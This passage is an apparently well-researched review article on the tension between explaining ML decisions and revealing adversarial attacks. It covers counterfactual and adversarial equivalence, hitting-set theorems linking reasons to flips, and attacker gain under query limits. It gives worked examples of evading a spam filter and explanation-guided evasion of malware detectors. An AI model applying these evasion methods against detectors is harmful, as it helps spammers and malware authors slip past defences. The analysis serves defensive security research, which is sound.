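# Should explanation methods reveal why an adversarial input fools a model?

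## Adversarial examples, explanation methods and the question they raise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model's output becomes wrong while the correct answer stays the same. An explanation method takes a model and an input and returns a reason for the model's output. Security researchers study adversarial examples to make models harder to fool. Explanation methods come from a different field, which tries to make opaque models intelligible to the people who build them or are affected by their decisions. Running an explanation method on an adversarial input may show the model's owner what went wrong, but it may also show an attacker how to fool the model again. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about how much such an explanation should reveal.

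### What makes an input adversarial

Let f be the model and x an input whose correct label is y, and suppose that the model gets it right, so f(x) = y. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example when it meets three conditions:

- d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The change stays within the perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the attacker may make under some stated distance measure d.
- f(x′) ≠ y. The model's output is now wrong.
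- The correct label of x′ is still y.

The last condition, that the model's new label is wrong, is needed because a small change to an input can also change its correct label. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) illustrates this with an imagined image classifier that is always right. A search that starts from a picture of a 3 will find a similar picture that the classifier labels 9, but that picture really is a 9. Such a classifier has boundaries between its classes but no adversarial examples. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) meets the condition by requiring that people do not notice the change, since the correct label can hardly have changed if nobody can see a difference.

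The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each number in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The 0.007 is the max norm of the change, meaning the largest change to any single number in the image. A person still sees the same panda, but GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection, now labels it "gibbon" (see the picture caption in the 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*).

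Attacks differ in what the attacker knows, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, maintains the current vocabulary. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. The panda attack was white-box because it used the network's own gradient (how much its error changes with each pixel). In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the outputs, but NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or obtains a surrogate model, builds the adversarial example on it, and uses that example on the target. This works because, as Goodfellow and colleagues report, models with different architectures and different training data often misclassify the same example.

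Real criminals may not use optimisation to fool a model. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, whose creators had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation.

### What an explanation returns

Vadillo and colleagues list several forms of explanation, among them scores for the features of an input, comparisons with typical members of a class, and simplified rules. The two forms that matter most here are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations, and an example from Freiesleben shows the difference. A woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. She enters her age, salary, capital, number of open loans and number of pets, and the bank's model rejects her application.

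A feature attribution scores each of these entries for its influence on the refusal. The salary might get a high score and the open loans a lower one, while the pets should get zero. (For a photograph, the features are pixels and the scores form a heat map, which researchers often call a saliency map.) A counterfactual explanation gives her a small change to the application that would have altered the outcome. For example, her application would have been approved if her salary had been €5,000 higher and she had had one fewer open loan.

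Suppose the model has learned a senseless association with pets, and the applicant gets the loan by claiming two more than she owns. Her ability to repay hasn't changed, so if the refusal was correct, the acceptance is a mistake and her second application is an adversarial example. But "with two more pets you would have been accepted" is also a valid and truthful counterfactual explanation of the refusal. The salary advice is different, because an applicant who really earns €5,000 more is a better risk, and the correct answer may change along with the model's. As Freiesleben points out, the same optimisation problem yields both counterfactuals and adversarial examples. *FAME* (2026) also connects explanations with attacks, presenting an attribution method that its authors built from their own earlier attack.

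### Four degrees of insight

The question of whether an explanation should reveal why an input fools a model is too vague, because the answer may well differ between a bare warning and a full diagnosis. The table separates four degrees of insight, using the panda example throughout.

| Degree | What the recipient learns | Example | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | This input looks manipulated | A warning not to trust the label "gibbon" | An operator, to hold the picture back; an attacker, to learn that the attempt failed |
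| Location | These features carried the decision | A heat map in which "gibbon" rests on bits of background | An analyst checking an alert; an attacker choosing where to make a change |
| Direction | These changes flip the output | The pixel values to raise and the ones to lower | An engineer, to add the case to the training data; an attacker, to repeat it |
| Cause | This general weakness of the model is at work | The network adds up thousands of tiny changes almost linearly | A designer, to retrain the model; an attacker, to go after other models as well |

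An operator can use an explanation method to flag attacks without sharing the explanation. *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (2020) describes a detector that computes a saliency map for the incoming image, then compares the model's prediction on that image with its prediction on an image produced from the map. A mismatch suggests an attack, and the operator needs to see only the verdict. Even detection is hard to do reliably, though. NIST cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence against them.

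The clearest example of a cause is the one Goodfellow and colleagues proposed for the success of the panda attack. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Raising each number with a positive weight by ε and lowering each number with a negative weight by ε shifts the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. No input number changes by more than ε, but the shift in the total grows with n. If the average size of a weight were 0.01 and an image had 150,000 numbers, changing each number by 0.007 would shift the total by 10.5. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them. For a purely linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, a small change to every pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

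This idea gave a fast way of generating adversarial examples, and a larger network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of them. The method's speed also made it practical to train a network on such examples, which cut that error rate to 17.9%.

Causes are also the least certain kind of insight, and an explanation can get the direction exactly right but the cause wrong. In Freiesleben's survey of the debate, Szegedy and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to improbable regions of the input space, Tanay and Griffin argue that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for them, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute them to non-robust features, which are patterns that help a model predict correctly but that a tiny change can reverse.

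The degrees are also not strictly ordered by how useful they are to an attacker. A direction for one photograph may be useless on the next, while a cause can yield directions for any input once somebody has worked out its consequences. Usefulness also depends on the attacker. Someone who crops and blurs phishing pages probably has little use for a theory about the linearity of neural networks, but might find a heat map very useful.

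In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", security researchers' term for a survey), Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on explanations in computer security. They found that three groups use explanations: model users such as malware analysts, model designers, and adversaries. Model users and adversaries handle explanations in similar ways but with opposite intentions, which complicates any attempt to match how much an explanation reveals to who receives it. Some of the work they reviewed provides explanations to users and designers but also exposes those explanations to adversaries.

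### When an ordinary explanation gives the attack away

The operator usually does not know which inputs are adversarial, so it is hard to follow the simple policy the four degrees suggest, of explaining ordinary inputs freely and adversarial inputs sparingly. An attribution method runs on every input it receives, and it may show the location of an attack that nobody has noticed.

Explanation methods often do reveal why an input fools a model when the attack is an adversarial patch. An attacker using a patch, such as a printed sticker, can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small region of the scene. In *SentiNet*, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) ran Grad-CAM on images without giving it any information about the attack. Grad-CAM is a standard attribution method that produces a coarse heat map from a network's final layers. The maps highlighted the malicious regions but also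 some harmless ones, and on one face-recognition input the map covered both the malicious pattern and the person's face.

The location alone was therefore not enough to flag an attack. Chou and colleagues isolated the suspicious region by subtracting the heat maps for other plausible labels, then pasted it onto clean images to see whether the model gave them the same wrong label. With this test added, the system caught 96.22% of attacks on average and let 95.36% of clean inputs through.

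More recent work on patches gives similar but more complicated results. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) shows maps of a face model's internal activity in which the patch stands out more than the rest of the face. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), which studies models that control robots from camera images, found high attribution values on both the patch and the real robot. The defence has to mask out the robot, whose position is known, to isolate the patch. This case is also easier than it looks, because the attribution explains a detector's score after the detector has already raised an alarm.

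Attackers can make a patch much harder to find. *IAP* (2025) reports on patches that its authors designed to be invisible. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell outside the attacked area in more than 70% of samples on every network tested except ResNet-50, where the figure was 53.7%. (The hottest point is a crude measure, and the rest of the map might still touch the patch.)

Faint changes that cover the whole image, like the one to the panda, leave even less for a person to see. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) attacked the image classifier VGG16 with three standard methods and compared the saliency maps for clean and attacked pictures. The two maps looked the same with every existing saliency method they tried, although the network's answer had changed. An analyst with such a map would presumably see the animal highlighted as usual, but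 with the wrong label.

Gu and Tresp then took the map for one label and subtracted the map for another, leaving only what favoured the first label over the second. The attack was visible in the resulting map. For a photograph of a vulture, the map highlighted the head when an attack failed, and the wings when an attack succeeded and the network labelled the bird a kite. Their evidence comes partly from inspecting the maps by eye, and they assume the attacker does not know about their method.

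*Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* starts from a seemingly contrary observation, that a small perturbation accumulates through the layers of a network and can alter the saliency map. Both observations could be true, because a difference between two maps may be large enough for a program to use but too small for a person to notice.

Whether an ordinary attribution reveals the location of an attack therefore depends on the kind of attack and the attribution method, so an operator cannot count on it either to reveal the location or to hide it. The location is useful to an analyst, or to a second attacker who wants to copy the first, but the attacker who placed the patch already knows it. Attackers can also sometimes get a location from another source. The attack in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), for example, uses an attribution from a surrogate model.

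### Falsified explanations and published weights

All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model used, whether or not that makes sense to a person. A separate problem is that attackers can falsify explanations. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) distinguishes attacks that change a model's prediction from attacks that change only the explanation, and *eXIAA* (2025) is about the second kind. Someone can also train a model to produce misleading heat maps without affecting its decisions, as Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) discuss in *DiffGradCAM*.

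Explanations can easily mislead people. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes a study with 205 participants in which an attacker changed only the framing of a language model's explanation for a wrong recommendation. When participants relied on the explanation, they trusted the bad advice nearly as much as good advice.

In these cases the recipient learns something untrue, whereas the dispute over revealing attacks is about whether true explanations are a problem because they are true. The two issues overlap in explanation-preserving attacks, where the attacker changes the prediction without changing the explanation, so a defender who relies on explanations sees no sign of the attack. Vadillo and colleagues cite earlier work that achieved this.

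Restricting a model's official explanations would not hinder anyone who has its weights, because they can compute as many gradients, attributions and counterfactuals as they like in private. The argument over explanations therefore matters mainly for models that outsiders reach through an interface. Even for those models, a restriction may not work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, notes that attackers can derive their own explanations and continue after the operator has switched off the official ones. Those attacks target training data or try to copy models, so the finding applies to adversarial examples only by analogy, though attackers' existing use of surrogate models suggests that it does apply.

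### How the dispute began

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning, remarked that one could call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, discussed what this implies for safety. They trained decision trees on two credit datasets and built a system that used counterfactuals to answer questions about its decisions, through text chat and a voice interface.

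One of its answers went to an applicant whom the model had declined. The model would have accepted the application if the savings account had held more than £100, if there had been no savings account, or if the account's status had been unknown. This shows the bank a flaw in the model, which treats people who hide their savings more favourably than people with modest savings, but it also shows applicants that they could benefit from hiding theirs. It is not obvious how anyone could reword the answer so that only the bank benefits.

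Sokol and Flach concluded that trying to make a system safer by making it transparent "may have the opposite effect", and that only a "fine line" separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. They thought counterfactuals leak more information than other explanations do, because they expose the boundary at which the decision changes. Counterfactuals reveal the exact thresholds of a decision tree and actual training records from a nearest-neighbour model. One counterfactual from their credit-scoring model combined four conditions and so revealed four thresholds.

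In the same paper, they recommend counterfactuals for debugging and for checking fairness, so they were not arguing for secrecy. One of their examples showed that a model would have changed its loan decision if the applicant had been a man. They asked anyone who proposes an explanation method to also assess its effects on security and privacy. Their evidence was a handful of explanations, and they did not carry out an attack.

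Other papers made similar points. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a framework for assessing explanation methods, included safety requirements and noted their close relation to adversarial attacks. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) asked designers to weigh transparency against security explicitly when designing the explainer. In *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, Yan (2022) described a "seemingly irreconcilable tension" between transparency and gaming, meaning that people misreport their features to get the outcome they want, and traced the gaming to points close to the decision boundary. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explanations in computer security analytics, said that explanations are an essential part of analysts' work but that adversaries can use them to strengthen attacks.

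The argument for withholding an explanation is strongest when the explanation is faithful, because a faithful account of how an input fooled a model is close to a description of a working exploit. The person most eager to read it may be the one who intends to use it. Defenders have to deal with every weakness because an attacker needs only one. The operator of a public interface also cannot reliably tell honest users from dishonest ones, so any explanation offered to honest users is available to attackers too.

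People who favour revealing can reply that a capable attacker already has surrogate models, inexpensive queries and explanation tools. The engineer and the applicant depend on the official explanation, because she cannot repair a fault that nobody has described to her, and he may not otherwise learn that a bank refused him for an irrelevant reason. Withholding it would harm them both and do little to hinder the attacker. It would also slow the search for causes, which can help produce defences, as when Goodfellow and colleagues published a defence alongside their explanation of adversarial examples.

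Each argument depends on how much more an attacker can learn with an explanation than without one. Sokol and Flach asked how many explanations, of how many data points, it takes to steal or game a model, but left the answer to future work.

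## How much attack information an explanation contains

Part of the question that Sokol and Flach left open has a mathematical answer. Before measuring what attackers gain in practice, one can use logic to determine which decision-altering changes to the input a reader could deduce from a correct explanation. A counterfactual explanation states such a change directly. If an explanation only lists reasons, a theorem is needed to establish which changes follow from it.

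### One search with two uses

Freiesleben writes the optimisation problem behind both counterfactuals and adversarial examples in roughly this form, with f, x and x′ again standing for the model, the original input and the changed input:

minimise over x′:  d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y*)

- d(x, x′), the distance between the two inputs, keeps the change small.
- y* is the output that the searcher wants, such as "approved" for a loan or "gibbon" for a picture of a panda.
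- d′(f(x′), y*) is the distance between the model's output on the changed input and the output that the searcher wants. It falls to zero when the change succeeds.
- λ is a positive number that sets the balance. With a large λ the search reaches y* even if that takes a big change, and with a small λ it stays close to x and may stop short.

People fit the search to a purpose mainly by choosing d. Someone who wants advice for a loan applicant will probably add up the absolute changes, which favours altering only a few features. Someone who wants an invisible change to a photograph will more often use the max norm or Euclidean distance, which favour tiny changes to many pixels. But both can use any of these distances, and the formula doesn't refer to the correct label of x′ or to the reason for the search. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the problem slightly differently,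 minimising d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y*, and conclude that the two procedures are formally equivalent.

### When the methods give the same answer

Practical methods solve this problem in different ways, so they can produce different results even when they share a formula. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues worked out when the results coincide in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021). They compared the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues with two attacks, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner. All three methods use the model's gradient.

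The proofs assume that the model's score is linear near the input, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the feature weights and a positive score means approval. Let s be the counterfactual method's target score, and let m = s − f(x) be the required change in score. Then all three methods move the input along the same line, parallel to w, and differ only in how far they move it.

| Method | Change to the input |
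|---|---|
| Counterfactual (Wachter and colleagues) | m·w / (‖w‖² + λ) |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | c·w |
| DeepFool | −f(x)·w / ‖w‖² |

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and c is the coefficient on changing the label in Carlini and Wagner's attack. In Wachter and colleagues' formulation, λ multiplies the distance term instead of the output term, so a smaller λ makes reaching the target more important.

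Suppose two features have weights 3 and 4, and an application scores −5 but needs 0. DeepFool adds 0.6 to the first feature and 0.8 to the second, which raises the score by exactly 5. The counterfactual method approaches the same changes as λ approaches zero. At λ = 25, it adds 0.3 and 0.4, which raises the score halfway to 0. Carlini and Wagner's attack also adds 0.3 and 0.4 when c is 0.2.

In general, then, the counterfactual coincides with the Carlini and Wagner example when c = m/‖w‖², and with the DeepFool example when the target score is 0, which is the decision boundary. (Pawelczyk and colleagues give a specific non-zero λ for the match. That value comes from a factor of 1/λ that goes missing in their appendix, and the match actually holds in the limit as λ goes to zero.)

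They also compared a counterfactual method, C-CHVAE, with an attack that produces "natural" adversarial examples. Both search inside a generative model, a network that turns short codes into realistic inputs. Their objectives are identical if they use the same generative model and C-CHVAE doesn't have to keep any features fixed. The results can still differ because each method samples its candidates.

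When the settings don't match exactly, the proofs give an upper limit on how far apart the results can be. For the gradient methods, this limit shrinks as the input gets closer to the decision boundary, so an explanation tool and an attack should give nearly the same answer for an applicant who only just missed approval.

Pawelczyk and colleagues checked the limits with logistic regression and small neural networks on datasets of 48,842 people whose income the models classified, 10,000 defendants considered for bail, and 1,000 credit applications. No measured distance exceeded its limit, although the limits were loose on the income data, where the gradients were larger. They also ranked the features by how each method changed them and compared the rankings. Methods of the same kind agreed closely, with average rank correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. Methods of different kinds agreed less.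 For example, the correlation between C-CHVAE and DeepFool was 0.63 for the neural network on the income data.

Two design choices in this experiment make the methods look more alike than they might be in use. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenters let the counterfactual methods change every feature, including those a real explanation tool would normally leave fixed, such as age and race. They also compared only the positions of the changed inputs and the rankings of the features, and didn't check whether the model's new answer was wrong. So they showed that explanation algorithms and attack algorithms find much the same points, but not that those points are adversarial examples. They end the paper by asking whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models, which depends on the correct answer at each point.

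### The true label and the nearest change

Freiesleben defines a counterfactual as the nearest input to x that gets a different output, whether that output is right or wrong. Under his definition, an adversarial example must get a wrong output but can lie anywhere within the perturbation budget.

The same search yields sensible advice on loan applications but mistakes on photographs. Freiesleben's explanation is that photographs have so many pixels that the training data cover only a tiny part of the possible images, and that real examples of different classes lie far apart. A search for an input close to a given photograph but in another class will therefore probably land on an image unlike anything in the training data, where the model is unreliable. A loan form has a few features that depend on each other in simple ways, and the search changes only some of them, so it more often finds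 an input on which the model is reliable. He leaves open whether a better distance measure for images would produce fewer mistakes.

An explanation should show the nearest change that would alter the decision, because a more distant one can include features that made no difference. Suppose the nearest change that would get a woman her loan is a higher salary, but the bank shows her a slightly more distant one that also replaces "female" with "male". That change would work too, but she would wrongly conclude that her sex had counted against her. An attacker doesn't need the nearest input and may even prefer a more distant one, because adversarial examples further past the decision boundary transfer better to other models.

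Freiesleben's distinction is convincing as a definition but does little to help the operator decide what to disclose. The optimisation problem doesn't include the correct label, so solving it can't separate the salary advice from the advice about pets. Someone has to add that information, for example by allowing only changes that would make the applicant a better risk.

He also separates changes that work on the model from changes that work in the world. An applicant who sets out to earn €5,000 more may need years, and by then she is older and the bank may have replaced its model. An applicant who lies only has to type the higher number, so if the bank doesn't check the entry, the counterfactual helps him sooner than it helps the honest applicant.

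### What the changed features mean to a person

Browne and Swift accept that the two procedures are the same and ask why one seems to explain so much more than the other. They reject two answers suggested by Wachter and colleagues, that attacks use unsuitable distances and that they produce images that could not occur in reality. Su and colleagues fooled networks by changing a single pixel, which is about as selective as a change can be, and the result still explains nothing. Other researchers have printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with cheap cameras and fooled the network again, so such images can occur.

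They answer that the difference lies in what the changed features mean to the reader. An applicant can understand both "your income was too low" and "your sex counted against you," even though the second gives her grounds to reject the decision. Nobody learns anything from being told how red one pixel would have to be for the model to change its label from "building" to something else. The mathematics is the same for a list of pixel values and a list of meaningful features.

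Freiesleben objects that meaning can't define the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals, since both can occur with or without meaningful features. Ballet and colleagues built adversarial examples for tables of meaningful features by changing those experts consider irrelevant, and Goyal and colleagues produced image counterfactuals that people seem to understand. The two positions are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because Browne and Swift describe when a change works as an explanation, while Freiesleben describes when it works as an attack.

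An attacker can use a change without understanding it, since a program can apply 150,000 pixel changes that no person could follow. A counterfactual made of pixels is therefore nearly worthless as an explanation but can still be used as an attack, while one made of salaries and loans can serve both purposes. Browne and Swift hope that researchers will learn what the units inside a network respond to. They imagine explaining, for example, that a network would have classified a picture as a car if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. An engineer could learn something from that, but an attacker could also learn to try adding hubcaps.

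### Reasons and flips in a spam filter

Many explanations list the features behind a decision without naming a change that would alter it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that, for any single input, the complete list of reasons also determines which features one has to change to alter the output. Handing out the complete list may therefore be no safer than naming those features.

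A toy spam filter flags a message when it contains a link and also has an unknown sender or urgent wording. The filter flags a message that has all three features.

A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the message is flagged, whatever its other features are, but would not if any feature were removed from the set. This message has two, {link, sender} and {link, wording}. The set {sender, wording} is not sufficient, because the filter lets through messages without links.

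A minimal flip is a set of features that someone can change to clear the message, where again every feature in the set is needed. There are also two of these, {link} and {sender, wording}. Changing the sender alone doesn't work, because the link and the urgent wording are still enough to flag the message.

Anyone who has one complete list can compute the other. A hitting set for a list of sets is a set that shares at least one member with every set on the list. The minimal hitting sets of the reasons are the flips:

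- {link} shares a member with both reasons, so it is a flip.
- {sender, wording} shares "sender" with one reason and "wording" with the other, so it is a flip.
- {sender} shares nothing with {link, wording}, so it is not.

We can also recover the two reasons from the flips, because a set that hits both flips must contain the link and either the sender or the wording.

A change that clears the message must alter at least one feature in every reason, because any reason left intact still guarantees the flag. Conversely, if a set of features includes at least one from every reason, the features outside the set contain no complete reason. They can't guarantee the flag by themselves, so some new setting of the features inside the set must clear the message.

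The theorem covers which features to change but not what to change them to. This makes no difference for yes-or-no features, which can only change one way. For a salary or a pixel, the attacker still doesn't know whether to raise or lower the value and has to search for one that works.

The true label is missing here too. A spammer who needs people to click a link gains nothing from removing the link. The flip {sender, wording} is much more useful to him, because the message is still spam but the filter lets it through.

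### Giving out one reason at a time

The operator could disclose only part of the list. The table shows what a reader who doesn't know the filter's rule can work out about the same message.

| Disclosed | What follows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The reason {link, sender} | Every flip changes the link or the sender | Whether changing just one of them is enough |
| Both reasons, with the assurance that there are no others | Both flips | Nothing about which features to change |
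| The flip {link} | Removing the link works, and every reason includes the link | The part played by the sender and the wording |
| The flip {sender, wording} | Changing both works, and every reason includes at least one of them | That removing the link is enough |

An attacker who sees the reason {link, sender} has two single changes to try, removing the link or using a known sender, but only removing the link works. A single flip, by contrast, gives the attacker a change that is sure to work. This supports Sokol and Flach's view that counterfactuals leak more than other explanations.

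Disclosure is hard to keep partial if the filter explains every message it flags. A spammer who reads {link, sender} can forge a known sender and send the message again. The filter flags it again, and the only explanation left is {link, wording}, so after two explanations he has the complete list. A realistic filter might take far more rounds, and experiments are needed to measure how much explanations speed up real attacks.

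### From one message to the whole model

An earlier theorem covers the whole model instead of one input. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an explanation of an output as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output for every input with those values. A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees some other output. An explanation and a counterexample "break" each other when they give the same feature different values. The theorem shows that every explanation of an output breaks every counterexample to it, and that the complete list of either can be used to compute the other.

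For the spam filter, the global explanations of a flag are {link, unknown sender} and {link, urgent wording}, and the counterexamples are {no link} and {known sender, calm wording}. These lists are the same for every message, and they match the lists for the single message only because it had all three features. If a message has a link and an unknown sender but calm wording, its only reason is {link, sender} and its flips are {link} and {sender}, so using a known sender is enough to avoid the flag.

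A complete global explanation would reveal much more to an attacker than a complete explanation of one decision, because it would cover every input and include the new values as well as the features to change. To alter the output for a particular message, the attacker would find the counterexample nearest to it, copy its values for those features, and leave the rest of the message unchanged.

Ignatiev and his co-authors call the result an adversarial example, which they define as the nearest input with a different output. By Freiesleben's definition, that is a counterfactual, which may or may not be an attack. Ignatiev's team trained networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 5 and 6, reduced the images to black and white, and allowed changes only within a small patch. For one picture of a 5, with a patch of 20 pixels, they found 20 explanations of one pixel each. As long as the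 image outside the patch stayed fixed, leaving any one of those pixels unchanged was enough to keep the label. The only counterexample therefore changed all 20, and the network classified it as a 6. But the team had picked the patch because its pixels should be crucial for telling the digits apart, so the altered picture may actually look like a 6 and not be an attack.

### Adding a perturbation budget

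Neither theorem includes the perturbation budget ε, so a flip may change a feature by any amount. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, point out that the 2019 theorem doesn't readily carry over to explanations of single inputs, and suggest the missing budget as one cause. They redefine reasons and flips to consider only inputs within distance ε of the original. A reason is then a minimal set of features that, if held fixed, guarantees the output for every input within the budget. They prove that reasons and flips are still each other's minimal hitting sets, for any budget and any of the standard distance measures.

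One of their examples shows how the budget affects the explanation. A model takes three features and outputs 1 when the first is between 0 and 2 and four times the first is at least the sum of the other two. The original input is (1, 1, 1). With no limit on the changes, the only reason contains all three features, because a large enough change to any one of them alters the output. If the changes can add up to at most 1, fixing the first feature is enough to keep the output at 1, because the other two can then sum to at most 3, which is less than four times the first. The only reason is now the first feature, which is also the only flip. A reader of this explanation therefore learns that any attack within that budget must change the first feature.

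The explanation comes from a search for attacks. Huang and Marques-Silva's basic algorithm starts with every feature fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a robustness checker looks for an adversarial example within the budget. If it finds one, the algorithm fixes the feature again. The features that remain fixed at the end are the reason, and the operator may have collected several adversarial examples along the way. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that computing flips first and then their hitting sets is often faster than computing the smallest reason directly.

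### Long lists and approximate scores

The duality requires the complete list of reasons, which can be very long. Suppose a filter flags any message with at least 10 of 20 suspicious features. A message with all 20 has 184,756 minimal reasons, one for each way of choosing 10 features. An attacker who knew the rule could evade the filter without the list by removing any 11 features, so a short statement of the cause can help them more than many individual reasons.

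The computation is also hard. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, though *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* notes that modern solvers manage it in practice. The difficulty depends on the type of model. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that anyone with a decision tree can efficiently compute all the flips for an input, which is not true of all the reasons. For a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that even deciding whether any input receives a given output is NP-complete. Huang and Marques-Silva tested their method on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 units. Exact methods had previously handled only a few tens of units, but these networks are still tiny compared with one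 that classifies photographs.

Most explanation tools in use don't compute sufficient reasons. In their 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues call the common model-agnostic methods heuristic because they offer no formal guarantee about the model. In experiments, however, they found a strong correlation between feature changes that flip a prediction and the output of SHAP, a popular attribution method, so SHAP scores may still help an attacker find which features to change.

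An attacker can't always tell from such scores which change will get his message past the spam filter. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which is calculated by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the output. If we start from a message with no link, a known sender and calm wording, the link gets a score of 2/3, and the unknown sender and urgent wording get 1/6 each. A message with all three features gets exactly the same scores from a different filter, which flags a message that has a link or that has both an unknown sender and urgent wording. Removing the link gets the message past the original filter but not this one, and the attacker can't tell from the scores which filter he is facing.

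## The case for withholding: what attackers gain from explanations

An explanation can contain a complete attack and still do no harm, for example because no attacker ever sees it or because attackers already know what it contains. The deductions in the last section are therefore only part of the case for withholding an explanation. The whole argument has four premises:

1. The explanation contains information that an attacker can use.
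2. The attacker receives the explanation.
3. The attacker could not get the same information as cheaply in another way.
4. The added harm from attacks outweighs the benefit of the explanation.

The operator should withhold the explanation if all four are true, but this argument fails if any is false. The hitting-set duality shows that explanations contain attack information, but not that attackers receive or need it. Experiments can test usefulness, access and cost, but comparing harm with benefit needs a different kind of evidence.

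### What a direction is worth

Suppose a linear model has 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who wants to raise the score may change each feature by 0.01. Each change moves the score up or down by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the attacker only has to choose the right sign for each change.

An attacker who knows nothing about the weights has to choose the sign of each change at random. About half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so the total shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. An attacker with a gradient explanation can get every sign right, because the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. With the same perturbation budget, the score then rises by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0, a hundred times that standard deviation. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of features, so it would be tenfold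 for 100 features and a thousandfold for a million.

The main objection to withholding applies here, because the attacker could find the signs without an explanation. If the interface returns numerical scores, the attacker can query the original input, then raise one feature at a time and see whether the score goes up. That takes 10,001 queries, one for the original and one for each feature, so the explanation saves the attacker 10,000 queries.

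Even this overstates the saving, because an attacker rarely needs every sign. Suppose the attacker divides the features into equal blocks and tries one random pattern of changes on each. If a pattern lowers the score, the opposite pattern raises it by the same amount, so the attacker can keep the better of the two. The table shows how far the score rises on average.

| Queries | Rise without the explanation | Rise with the explanation | Difference |
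|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, give or take 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101 (blocks of 100 features) | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 1,001 (blocks of 10 features) | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 10,001 (single features) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Suppose the score has to rise by 0.2 to change the decision. An attacker who can make 1,001 queries will succeed with or without the explanation, which only saves time. If the operator blocks accounts after 100 queries, the attacker needs the explanation to succeed. If the score only has to rise by 0.005, a random guess works about three times in ten. The explanation is more valuable when the interface returns only labels, because a shift of 0.0001 rarely changes a label, so the attacker can't see which way the score moved.

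In *SoK*, their 2026 survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday write the attacker's extra gain in a general form:

gain = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

- M measures how well the attack A works, for example as the share of malicious files that it gets past a detector.
- o is the model's ordinary output, such as a label or a score.
- e is the explanation.
- K is whatever else the attacker knows.
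- Q is the number of queries the attacker can make.

The formula compares the same attacker with and without the explanation, but many studies don't. Liu and colleagues, for example, built an attack that uses explanations to choose which parts of an image to disturb, then works out whether the image was in the model's training data. It did much better than older attacks, but so did a version that used no explanations. Much of the improvement therefore came from the new way of querying the model.

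### Evading malware detectors and image classifiers

In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) compared evasion with and without explanations on eight models. Five of the models classified Windows programs as malware or harmless from 1,549 yes-or-no features recording what each program did in an isolated test environment. Two used EMBER, a public malware dataset with 2,351 features per file, and one recognised handwritten digits. The attacker knew which features a model used but not how the model worked.

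In the plain attack, the attacker changed a malware sample's features step by step until the model called it harmless. For the yes-or-no features, the attacker could add behaviour but not remove any, so that the program could keep working. On the digits, the attack added random noise to the background and left the strokes alone. In the guided attack, the attacker first ran an attribution method on the original input and then changed only the features that favoured the correct label. The method was SHAP for digits and LIME for malware. (LIME fits a simple linear model to the target's answers on many altered copies of the input.)

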